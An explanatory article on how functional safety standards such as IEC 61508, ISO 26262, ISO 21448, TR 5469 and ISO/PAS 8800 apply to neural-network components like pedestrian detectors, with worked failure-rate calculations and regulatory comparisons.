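# Functional safety standards and AI ethics principles for learned components in safety-critical systems

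## Safety functions, learned components and the two kinds of rule

Functional safety standards set out how engineers must specify, build and test the electronic systems on which people's physical safety depends. AI ethics principles state general values for artificial intelligence, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, in the late 1990s, for systems in which programmers wrote the software line by line. Most AI ethics principles date from the late 2010s onward and are meant for every use of AI, from hiring to policing. Both kinds of rule now apply to learned components. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

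### A brake built twice

An automatic emergency brake for pedestrians is a safety function, a function meant to prevent or reduce harm. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built one, called SMIRK, for a driving simulator and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They published the code, data and safety argument, and warn against ever putting it in a real car.

Part of SMIRK consists of written rules. A radar measures an object's distance and how fast the gap is closing, and a short program calculates the time to collision. An object counts as a threat if that time is below four seconds, or about 78 metres at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h. A braking system made only of written rules could brake hard for every threat. Any engineer could read that rule and work out what the car would do at every distance and speed.

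Such a brake would also stop for a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues wanted the car to brake "if and only if" it was about to hit a pedestrian, so the system had to distinguish people from other objects. Nobody knows how to write a rule that identifies a person from the 360,960 pixels of SMIRK's camera image, whatever the person's posture or clothing, so the team trained a neural network to do it. A second network flags images unlike those in the training data, and a few handwritten rules reject absurd detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.

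Borg and colleagues set error rates for the trained detector, which engineers do not do for a calculation such as dividing a distance by a speed. The detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, and it may miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. False detections may not exceed 0.1% per image. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images (half a second of video), it may miss a person in at most one image. These figures apply only within SMIRK's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Those conditions are a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

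The United States requires the same function in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, *Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. A car must brake automatically for pedestrians at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h, and in track tests it must avoid touching a mannequin. An adult mannequin crosses the road, stands in it or moves along it, in some tests after dark, and a child mannequin emerges from behind two parked cars. Engineers also drive the car at 80 km/h over a steel plate and between two stationary vehicles to check that it does not brake hard unnecessarily. The pass criteria are the same whether the car recognises the mannequin by written rules or by a trained network.

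### Hazard, risk and the required level

In a basic guide to IEC 61508, the IEC (2004) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. A sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation around the windings may protect against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input.

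A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting, and treats a system as safe when its risk is below that level. Passengers on a commercial flight, for example, accept less risk than a military crew in the same aircraft.

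The IEC guide shows how engineers get from a hazard to a requirement, using a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. An operator who lifts the cover to clean the blade could lose a hand. A hazard analysis gives the safety function: once the cover has risen 5 millimetres, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then gives the safety integrity, which is how certain it must be that the function will work when needed. That depends on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover. The guide assigns this machine level 2 of 4. The engineers must set both requirements before they design anything.

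Borg and colleagues did the same exercise for their brake, SMIRK, and found two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, somebody will probably die, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. This second hazard is easy to underrate, and it means that a designer cannot make the brake safe simply by making it trigger more readily.

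Engineers divide the causes of dangerous failure into random and systematic ones. A relay contact wears out unpredictably, but testing many relays gives a failure rate, and a second relay in the circuit lowers the risk. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or data, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer typed four seconds where the analysis required five, every car with that program has the fault, and a second computer running the same program would repeat it. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic.

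A trained detector can also cause harm when nothing has broken and the code has no errors. For example, it may fail to recognise a person in an unfamiliar posture. Car engineers call this kind of limit in what a system can do a functional insufficiency. They wrote a separate standard for it, ISO 21448, because their main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. It has one scale for functions that a plant rarely uses and another for functions in frequent or continuous use, as the equipment maker Omron explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* The limits for frequent or continuous use are as follows:

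| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures, running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For a safety function that is rarely used, the limit applies to the probability that it fails when needed. At SIL 2, that probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

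Failure-rate targets are only part of what a SIL requires. Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail at random, but not how often undiscovered mistakes will cause failures. For these systematic failures, the standard therefore prescribes working methods, which become stricter at each higher level. A SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor through software to brake, so strictly speaking a chip or a program has no SIL of its own. Where several functions share equipment and are not sufficiently independent, the highest of their levels applies to all of that equipment.

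Cars have their own grades, the automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A up to ASIL D. Engineers grade a hazard by judging how severe the injury would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could still control the outcome. An attentive driver therefore lowers the grade of SMIRK's missed pedestrian but has almost no effect on the grade of a ghost stop. The US transport department's Volpe Center considers it a strength of ISO 26262 that its hazard grades, unlike SILs, do not depend on a failure rate. The drawback is that no exact conversion exists between an ASIL and a SIL.

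Aviation letters its levels in the opposite order. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the French aircraft, rail and car industries, describes development assurance levels from E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, to A, where it would be catastrophic. Severity determines the level, but the system's architecture can modify it. For example, a backup that takes over when equipment fails may allow a lower level for that equipment.

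### From requirement to tested code

The standards assume that development follows a sequence called the V-model. Engineers state what the system must do, break that down into requirements for each part, design the parts, and write the code. They then test in the reverse direction, from single pieces of code up to the whole vehicle. Diagrams show the steps up to coding going down one side of a V and the tests going up the other. The sequence is meant to catch mistakes early, because a wrong requirement costs far more to correct once people have built on it.

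Traceability links the steps in the sequence. In SMIRK, for example, the top requirement is to brake before hitting a pedestrian. One of the requirements under it might be to raise a signal when the time to collision drops below four seconds. A few lines of code implement this rule, and two tests check it at 70 km/h. A stationary object 77 metres ahead must trigger the signal, and one 79 metres ahead must not. An assessor can trace any requirement to its code and test, and any line of code back to the requirement it serves. This reveals requirements that have not been implemented and code that does something no requirement calls for.

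Each sector has its own version of this. Delseny and colleagues list the main software principles of ISO 26262 as strict requirements management, successive layers of requirements, tests at several levels, and version control for every file. The aviation software standard DO-178C is more detailed about code. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) cites the standard's coverage criterion, under which developers must test the conditions that contribute to each decision in a program. In many industries, the results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case for SMIRK's learned component, which covered one detector on an empty road in good weather, used 34 pieces of evidence.

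Training replaces the middle of this sequence. Developers collect images and label each one, for instance by marking where a pedestrian stands. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program feeds it the images, uses a loss function to measure how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The developers then freeze the parameters and test the network on images not used in training. Requirements still come before training and tests still come after it, but nobody has written down how to tell a person from a cone, so an assessor who traces a requirement through to the implementation reaches a large set of numbers that no person chose. Tambon and colleagues conclude that a specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code,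 and that most existing standards therefore do not fit such software.

### Principles for artificial intelligence

More kinds of organisation issue AI ethics principles than issue safety standards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a set in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted another in 2021. National governments, expert groups, professional societies and technology companies have issued many more. Most sets are addressed to anyone who develops or uses AI and list a few values, with a paragraph explaining each but no failure rates or test procedures. Common values are fairness, transparency, human oversight, accountability, privacy and safety.

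Engineers can still use the values if they translate them into requirements themselves. Borg and colleagues ranked fairness among SMIRK's highest priorities and interpretability, the degree to which a human observer can understand the model, as a medium priority. Fairness then shaped their requirements for the training data, and they also required the detector to recognise pedestrians whatever their size or appearance. The word "fairness" doesn't specify how far the miss rate for children may differ from the rate for adults, so someone on the project has to set a numerical limit.

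Human oversight is harder to translate. Although a driver who watches the road can make up for a missed pedestrian, a ghost stop is over before anyone could intervene. Oversight of an emergency brake therefore cannot mean having a person ready to step in. Perhaps it could mean reviewing the design beforehand or the braking record afterwards.

### Who checks, and what a breach costs

A rule's effect on a manufacturer depends heavily on who checks it and what happens when the manufacturer ignores it. The rules that apply to learned components fall into six levels based on these criteria.

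| Rung | Example | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | OECD principles on AI | Nobody, unless a company volunteers | Criticism |
| Voluntary standard | ISO 26262 for cars | The maker, or an assessor whom the maker hires | No certificate; a weaker position in court |
| Standard required by contract | IEC 61508 in a factory owner's order | The customer | Rejected delivery, damages |
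| Standard cited in law | Railway software standards in the EU | An independent assessor | No permission to operate, unless the maker justifies another route |
| Statute, with the regulations under it | US Standard No. 127 on emergency braking | The maker first, then the regulator | Recall, fines |
| Approval by a regulator | Certification of an airliner | The regulator, before service | The aircraft may not fly |

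A voluntary standard can become more binding without a change to its text. The IEC guide offers IEC 61508 to buyers as a way to specify what a supplier must deliver, and a signed contract then makes compliance a duty. In Britain, a regulator also gives the standard more force. English law requires operators to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to assess whether they have (Ladkin, 2008). A company may ignore the standard, but it must then justify its handling of risk by other means.

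Delseny and colleagues write that the car industry follows ISO 26262 at least for commercial advantage. In an earlier report, written while the standard was awaiting its final ballot, the National Academies cited litigation, which already gave car makers a great deal to lose from an unsafe product. Litigation does put pressure on car makers, but only after a crash has happened.

Standards have more force when the law cites them, as it does for railways. European rail legislation cites technical specifications, which in turn cite standards, and an independent assessor must examine the safety case before approval. The software standard EN 50128, in the form that Delseny and colleagues describe, accepted AI only for functions below SIL 1 and advised against it for anything higher. In a voluntary document that would only be advice, but a rail manufacturer who wants to depart from the specifications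 must list the differences and submit them to the European Commission, which may refuse. EU product law is less strict and uses harmonised standards. A manufacturer who follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and a manufacturer who does not must show compliance another way. The EU's AI Act also uses harmonised standards.

A statute binds everyone, but only from the date it sets. US Standard No. 127, on automatic emergency braking, applies to cars built from September 2029, and on November 24, 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving that date to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment on the proposal, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. NHTSA proposed the delay because model year 2025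 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light in preliminary tests. It has also asked for data on false braking. Once the standard takes effect, manufacturers will certify their own cars, and the maker of a car that fails to comply may face a recall and civil penalties, which Congress increased in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*.

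Requiring a regulator's approval shifts the burden of proof to the maker, because the product stays out of service until an official is satisfied. It also affects how much of the development the regulator sees. The National Academies observe that the Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in the development of an aircraft's safety systems, whereas NHTSA more often gets involved near the end. An aircraft maker therefore has to explain to the regulator how a learned component was developed, while an American car maker has to show that the car stops in front of a test mannequin.

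## IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems

As in aircraft certification, a supplier who claims a safety integrity level (SIL) for a system under IEC 61508 must show an assessor how engineers developed it as well as how it performs. The standard has seven parts, including Part 2 on hardware and Part 3 on software. The current edition of Part 3 dates from 2010 and replaced the original 1998 version.

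Engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for undiscovered mistakes, so Part 3 sets no failure-rate limit for code. Its tables list techniques for each stage of development, from writing requirements to modifying a finished product. Each technique has one of four grades at each of the four SILs: highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation or not recommended.

Most of these techniques are forms of careful programming. Developers trace requirements to tests and tests back to requirements, limit the size of modules and the use of interrupts, and run tests that execute every statement and branch of the program. Measuring a failure probability by testing is only one of the dozens of techniques listed. A developer who uses a technique graded "not recommended" must justify it during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement.

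### The entry on artificial intelligence

The software architecture table has a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Its grade is neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices.

The row covers only the use of AI to help a running system recover from faults. Part 7 of the standard, which describes each technique, presents a related use favourably, stating that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". A camera network that recognises people does not correct faults, so on a literal reading the row does not apply to it. No other row in Part 3 mentions AI.

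The engineer at Analog Devices read the row more broadly, as advice against any AI above SIL 1, and gave complexity as a main objection. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, however, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, researchers at a German occupational safety institute, found no usable information on AI anywhere in the standard. They seem to be right for a person detector, since its developer cannot learn what to do from a single row about fault correction.

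The literal reading does not resolve the developer's difficulty either, because a neural network fits many of the other rows badly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC examined this problem in *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report published that January, which engineers call TR 5469. As a technical report, it describes methods and imposes no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as its own *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

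An annex to TR 5469 reviews the tables of Part 3 row by row. Most techniques work for the software libraries and compiled code that run a network, but many do not work for the trained model. Coding rules are "very difficult" to apply to the model, and formal proof is feasible only for portions of it. Test coverage is possible but means little, because networks typically have no branching statements and a single image can execute almost all the code. A developer could reach 100% coverage this way without learning which people the network will miss.

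### Systematic errors that look random

Suppose a warehouse robot stops when its neural network recognises a nearby person in camera images. Once the developers have frozen the network's parameters, the same image always produces the same answer. If the network misses a worker in grey overalls crouching against a grey wall, this is a systematic failure by the standard's definition, because every robot with the same network will miss the worker in every identical image.

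Nobody can list all the images that cause the model to miss a person. Which ones the camera encounters depends on who walks past, what they are wearing and the light, so over many hours the misses look random and engineers can measure their rate. TR 5469 describes such models as deterministic with outputs that seem probabilistic. A learned component therefore has systematic failures that engineers can describe only by their rate, and IEC 61508 has no procedure for that combination.

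The usual repair for a systematic failure also works less well for learned components. In conventional software, engineers design a countermeasure for each hazard and can test it separately. If they add images of crouching workers to a network's training data, they may also change how it responds to workers on ladders, so they have to test for every hazard again.

### One person in a thousand

Assume that the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and that the robot meets 10 people an hour:

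10 people per hour × 0.001 misses per person = 0.01 misses per hour

That is one miss every 100 hours. Ten encounters an hour count as frequent use, for which SIL 2 allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The detector's failure rate is 10,000 times this limit and 1,000 times the limit for SIL 1. It is not a poor detector by the standards of machine vision. Borg and colleagues allowed their experimental brake, SMIRK, to miss up to 7% of the pedestrians within 50 metres.

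To reach SIL 2, the detector could miss at most 1 person in 10 million. TR 5469 recommends deriving the size of a test from the target failure rate and the required confidence. For 95% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10 million, the detector would have to recognise about 30 million people without a miss. A robot that meets 10 people an hour would take about 340 years to meet that many.

The sum treats every miss as dangerous, which is too strict, because the robot may be moving away from the person. If only one miss in ten were dangerous, the detector would still be 1,000 times over the ceiling. The sum also assumes that the rate measured in testing holds in the warehouse. According to TR 5469, statistical evidence in general depends on test data that resemble the data in service, and it never gives a hard upper bound on errors. The National Academies report that training tends to favour common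 cases at the expense of rare ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases are more common in service.

Independence between encounters is a separate assumption, which affects the spacing of the misses but not their average of 0.01 per hour. If encounters are independent, misses occur singly and about 99% of hours pass without one. But if the network cannot recognise one worker, who uses a wheelchair and passes the robot ten times an hour, the safety function in that warehouse fails every time this worker passes. Robots elsewhere may never fail, so the average across all warehouses could still be 0.01.

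Counting images instead of people makes the problem worse. If images were independent, a detector that misses a person in 7% of images would miss the same person in five consecutive images only about twice in a million. But five images taken within half a second show nearly the same scene, and whatever caused the first miss is probably still there in the fifth. A developer who multiplies the per-image rates will get a figure that looks close to what a SIL requires but has little to do with the real risk.

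### Classifying the detector

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. A learned component can carry out a safety function itself, as the warehouse detector does. It can control equipment while a conventional safety function keeps the equipment safe. Engineers can also use AI as a tool for designing and developing a safety function. The report divides these uses into six usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration from a warehouse |
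|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A network recognises a person and the robot stops |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that makes automated decisions | A tool generates the stopping rule that engineers install |
| B2 | Development tool, without automated decisions | A tool suggests test scenarios to an engineer |
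| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network steers around people, so a separate safety device has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network counts parcels in a walled-off part of the computer |

The report also sorts AI into three technology classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear function whose few parameters an engineer has checked by hand would qualify. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no known set of methods would do so. A component can contain more than one class. For example, the code library that runs a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

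Class III has no accepted route at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing standards suffice for every class because the AI cannot affect the safety function. A component may keep learning in service only at level D.

The warehouse detector belongs at level A1 because its output stops the robot automatically. Its class depends on whether the developer can name the properties the network needs and a way to demonstrate each one. TR 5469 contains a nearly identical worked example, a mobile robot in an industrial warehouse. A network turns the camera images into a distance map, and a conventional program stops the robot if anything is too close. TR 5469 classifies this network as A1 and Class II.

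The first property in this example is specifiability, which is whether anyone can state what the network must do and which images it must handle. Domain shift occurs when the workplace differs from what the training images show. Robustness means that dirt, ageing or a small disturbance of the image does not change the result. The properties also include verifiability, interpretability and transparency. More generally, the report advises developers to consider how far a system acts without human control, how complex its surroundings are, whether an attacker could mislead it, and how mature the technology is.

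Developers then choose methods for the relevant properties and set acceptance criteria at each of three stages: acquiring data, training, and producing outputs. To make the robot's network verifiable, for instance, they define what counts as a correct output, measure performance on pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets, and decide in advance when testing may stop. In a similar example about cars, two people label every image independently and a third labels a random 10%.

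Test data must cover every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis, including its reasonable variations, and there must be enough data with enough diversity. The results must also stay stable when an image changes in ways a person would consider unimportant. One annex grades the methods by how demanding the application is, much as Part 3 of IEC 61508 does for programming. Cross-validation, which means training on several subsets of the data and testing on the remainder, is enough for less demanding uses. The most demanding uses require calculating how far an input can change before the answer changes.

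None of this sets a permissible miss rate for the detector. Class II means that developers have found suitable methods, but a Class II network may still miss 1 person in 1,000. Steimers and Bömer objected that the draft scheme based its classes on whether existing standards fit a technology, not on the technology's own features. The published version connects the classes to properties such as robustness, but the usage levels still don't account for how dangerous the whole system is, which was their other objection. A network that stops a slow cart and one that stops a heavy press are both A1, so the SIL must come from a separate risk assessment. Ladkin (2024), commenting on TR 5469 in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers it an open question how engineers can verify and validate learned subsystems in such applications at all.

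### A conventional guard around the network

The other way to close the gap is to take the safety function away from the network. Suppose the network steers the warehouse robot, and a laser scanner with a short conventional program cuts the motor power whenever anything enters a fixed zone around the robot. Engineers can develop the scanner under existing standards. The network moves from level A1 to level C, because it now affects only how often the scanner has to act.

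In the new sum, a person is in danger only if the network misses them and the scanner also fails. The network still produces 0.01 misses per hour. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the scanner may fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 of those misses:

0.01 misses per hour × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour

This multiplication depends on independence much more than the first sum did. If thick dust blinds both the camera and the scanner, and 1% of the network's misses happen in thick dust, the combined rate is at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 100 times the ceiling, however reliable the scanner is in clean air. A designer can avoid this problem by building the scanner to meet SIL 2 by itself, for all ten people an hour, and claiming no safety benefit from the network. The safety argument then no longer depends on the miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

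The guard reduces performance because a scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for both. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using the component. More refined guards calculate the limits from the machine's state, because a moving robot does not respond instantly to a command. These limits are usually conservative too, so the robot drives more slowly or brakes earlier than it would under the network alone.

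TR 5469 describes two alternatives that restrict the network less. In one, a monitor checks for signs of trouble, such as an image unlike the training data, and hands control to a simpler backup. The monitor may itself be a learned component with its own errors. The National Academies explain that networks learn only the features their training task requires, so a learned monitor does not react to a new kind of object that differs only in other features.

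The other alternative is to use several networks. If two independent detectors each miss 1 person in 1,000 and either can stop the robot, both miss the same person 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is ten times the SIL 2 ceiling. With three detectors, the rate is 10⁻⁸, well below the ceiling. These figures assume that the detectors fail independently, and there is good evidence against that assumption. Researchers can alter an image very slightly so that a network misreads it, and TR 5469 notes that other networks generally misread such images too, so different designs evidently share weaknesses. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labels, training data and sensors, and demonstrating through simulation that the networks do not fail from a common cause.

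A conventional guard is possible only where a simple device can detect the danger and a safe action is always available. The warehouse robot meets both conditions because the scanner detects any obstacle and a stationary robot harms nobody. A brake that stops automatically for pedestrians meets neither, because radar cannot tell a person from a traffic cone and needless hard braking is dangerous. TR 5469 acknowledges that a technical supervisor may not be feasible for highly complex decisions.

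A human supervisor cannot always substitute for a guard. The report's example is a driver who has not noticed black ice, does not understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. Without a guard, the network remains at level A1 and has to meet the failure target itself.

### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring the technology classes into the standard. The British standards body BSI gives the draft scope of Part 1 on its consultation page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Under this draft, IEC 61508 will apply directly to Class I software, but to Class II software only together with the additional requirements of a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It will not apply to Class III software, although the hardware that runs such software may still have a SIL.

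This would replace one row about fault correction with a general rule for AI, and a Class II detector could qualify under the standard for the first time. The row was under review when ISO and the IEC published TR 5469. The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 keeps the table of architecture techniques and adds an annex called "Data Driven Systems". Despite the annex's title, its headings concern systems with configurable parameters, not trained ones. The IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for formal approval on June 1, 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

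TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469 and covers the same three uses of AI. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. A joint group of experts in AI and in functional safety is writing TS 22440, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Car makers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

*Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists the subjects of Part 1 as properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, which are nearly those of TR 5469. But Part 1 will set requirements, whereas TR 5469 describes what developers typically consider. Developers now choose whether to match the test data to the hazard analysis and whether to put a guard around the network. Under Part 1, they could have to satisfy an assessor on both points.

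The specification is less far along than the new edition of IEC 61508, which depends on it. ISO and the IEC registered Part 1 of the specification as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on April 11, 2026. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will cover Class II detectors before the requirements for building them are final.

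## A pedestrian detector under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800

Three road-vehicle documents already apply to a neural network that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake, so car makers do not have to wait for the new edition of IEC 61508. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which can cause harm even when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to learned components.

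All three are voluntary, and the manufacturer or an assessor it hires checks compliance. ISO 26262 has more force because buyers expect it. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports that car manufacturers expect suppliers to work to the standard and deliver components that meet it. A supplier that ignores it therefore risks losing the order.

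### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

ISO 26262 requires evidence for each software component. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists the main items as a specification of the software's safety requirements, verification of each unit, and integration tests. Each requirement must also be traceable to the higher-level requirement above it.

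For a pedestrian brake, an engineer could begin with the requirement that the car brakes before it hits a pedestrian. This requires the detector to report every pedestrian within, say, 80 metres. The next level should state what the detector has to look for, precisely enough that one person could implement it and another could check the result. If the engineer describes a pedestrian as an upright figure with a head and two legs, the description excludes wheelchair users, a child bending down for a ball, and anyone whose legs are hidden by a parked car. It also includes shop mannequins and people on posters. The engineer can add exceptions, but they will never cover every case.

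Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, trace the difficulty of specifying a pedestrian detector to the category "pedestrian". A car that moves among people has to recognise human categories, and there is evidence that rules can define these only partly and that examples are needed for the rest. Some functions may therefore be impossible to specify even in principle, and engineers need machine learning most for these functions.

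The training images then take the place of the specification, but they are necessarily incomplete. If the network fails to detect someone climbing out of a parked car, an assessor has no text to consult to decide whether this is a fault. The answer depends on whether the people who labelled the images would have counted that person as a pedestrian.

Engineers can still specify parts of the task. Salay and colleagues suggest a rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which a developer can use to discard false detections. SMIRK, the experimental brake, similarly rejects pedestrians detected in mid-air. These rules can only exclude objects. Nobody has a rule sufficient to identify a pedestrian, which an engineer would need to catch a person the network has missed.

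### The 2017 analysis

Salay and colleagues reviewed the first edition of ISO 26262 (2011) and found five areas in which learned components needed different treatment. One was the missing specification, and another was the definition of a hazard, which covered only harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who overestimates a driving aid and stops watching the road is in danger even if the aid works as designed.

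Learned components also have their own kinds of fault, such as a poor training set or an unsuitable network layout. This was a smaller problem because every such fault has the same effect, a wrong output for some input, which the standard's failure analysis already covered. The fourth area was how much of the system engineers build by training, and the fifth was the standard's list of software techniques.

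That list contained 75 techniques, of which 34 applied to individual software units. About 40% of these made no sense for a trained model. For example, the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose has no counterpart in a network. Some techniques, such as testing at the limits of the input range, worked unchanged because they don't depend on how the component is built. Engineers can also inject faults into a network by breaking connections or changing parameters at random. Other techniques needed adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, reviewers read the code step by step, which they cannot do with a network.

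Radlak and colleagues, summarising two works by Salay's group, give a more favourable figure, reporting that developers could use or adapt 70% of the unit-level techniques that the standard highly recommends. But most of those that could be used unchanged belonged to the lower safety levels, where less is at stake. The analysis also did not examine how well the techniques catch the new kinds of failure, so a high percentage would not show that a detector is safe.

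Salay and colleagues advised ISO to permit machine learning only inside individual components, with programmed software connecting them. They wanted the standard to state the purpose of each technique, such as making an implementation easier to understand, so that developers could find an equivalent for neural networks. They also doubted that more or better training data alone could bring the error rate low enough for the higher integrity levels. For those levels they suggested, among other measures, using several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them would reveal a possible miss.

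ISO 26262 still has no rules written for machine learning. According to UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the third edition will adapt the software part to machine learning but will not appear until some time in 2027. That date may be optimistic, since the vocabulary part was still a working draft in March 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's (ISS) catalogue entry *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*.

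### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functions that depend on sensing and interpreting the surroundings. It distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency, and SMIRK has both. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so it isn't designed to stop for a person lying on the road. A performance insufficiency means that the system falls short at a task the requirements do cover. SMIRK's detector missed the pedestrian in 16% of the test images where the pedestrian was partly outside the picture.

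An insufficiency has an effect only when a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific feature of a driving scenario, such as a person stepping into the camera's view from the side. The detector then reports nothing, which ISO (2022) calls an output insufficiency. As a result, the car does not brake, which is hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. Harm follows if the person is in the car's path and the driver does not react in time.

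An accident may require two insufficiencies to coincide. ISO's example is a motorway driving aid with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. One triggering condition makes the aid steer along a wrong path, and another makes the camera fail to detect that the driver is inattentive. An accident requires both conditions and an inattentive driver.

ISO acknowledges that one could describe such a weakness as a systematic fault, but the two standards divide the work differently. Engineers using ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, while engineers using ISO 21448 examine whether the function would be safe even if the car did exactly what they intended.

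They sort driving scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the car behaves safely in them:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses an empty road in daylight | A person lies on the road and the detector does not respond |
| **Unknown** | An untested situation that the detector would handle | An untested situation in which the detector would fail |

Engineers test the car in the known hazardous scenarios, then change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through simulation and long test drives, and deal with any they find in the same way.

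The search has no natural end, so engineers need an acceptance criterion. ISO's example is a limit of one accident per X kilometres, where the manufacturer derives X from traffic statistics. The manufacturer must then estimate how likely its cars are to encounter a dangerous scenario that nobody has yet thought of, which is why so much of the debate about driverless cars concerns miles driven.

### From requirements to monitoring

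ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets out a safety lifecycle for learned components. ISO considered it impossible to set detailed process or product requirements because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Developers instead build an assurance argument for each project. They do the hazard analysis separately, under the other two standards.

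Hawkins (2025) works through most of this lifecycle for a stop sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. The steps would be the same for a pedestrian detector, but signs are easier because a British regulation defines what each one looks like.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component | Detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres |
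| Component | Report no stop sign where none exists, with a probability above 99% per frame |
| Component | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Trained model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Trained model | Keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs |
| Data | Use images representative of the car's own camera |
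| Data | Include only signs found on British roads |
| Data | Draw each box around the whole sign, even if something hides part of it |
| Data | Include equally many samples of each sign |
| Data | Cover every viable combination of the listed conditions |

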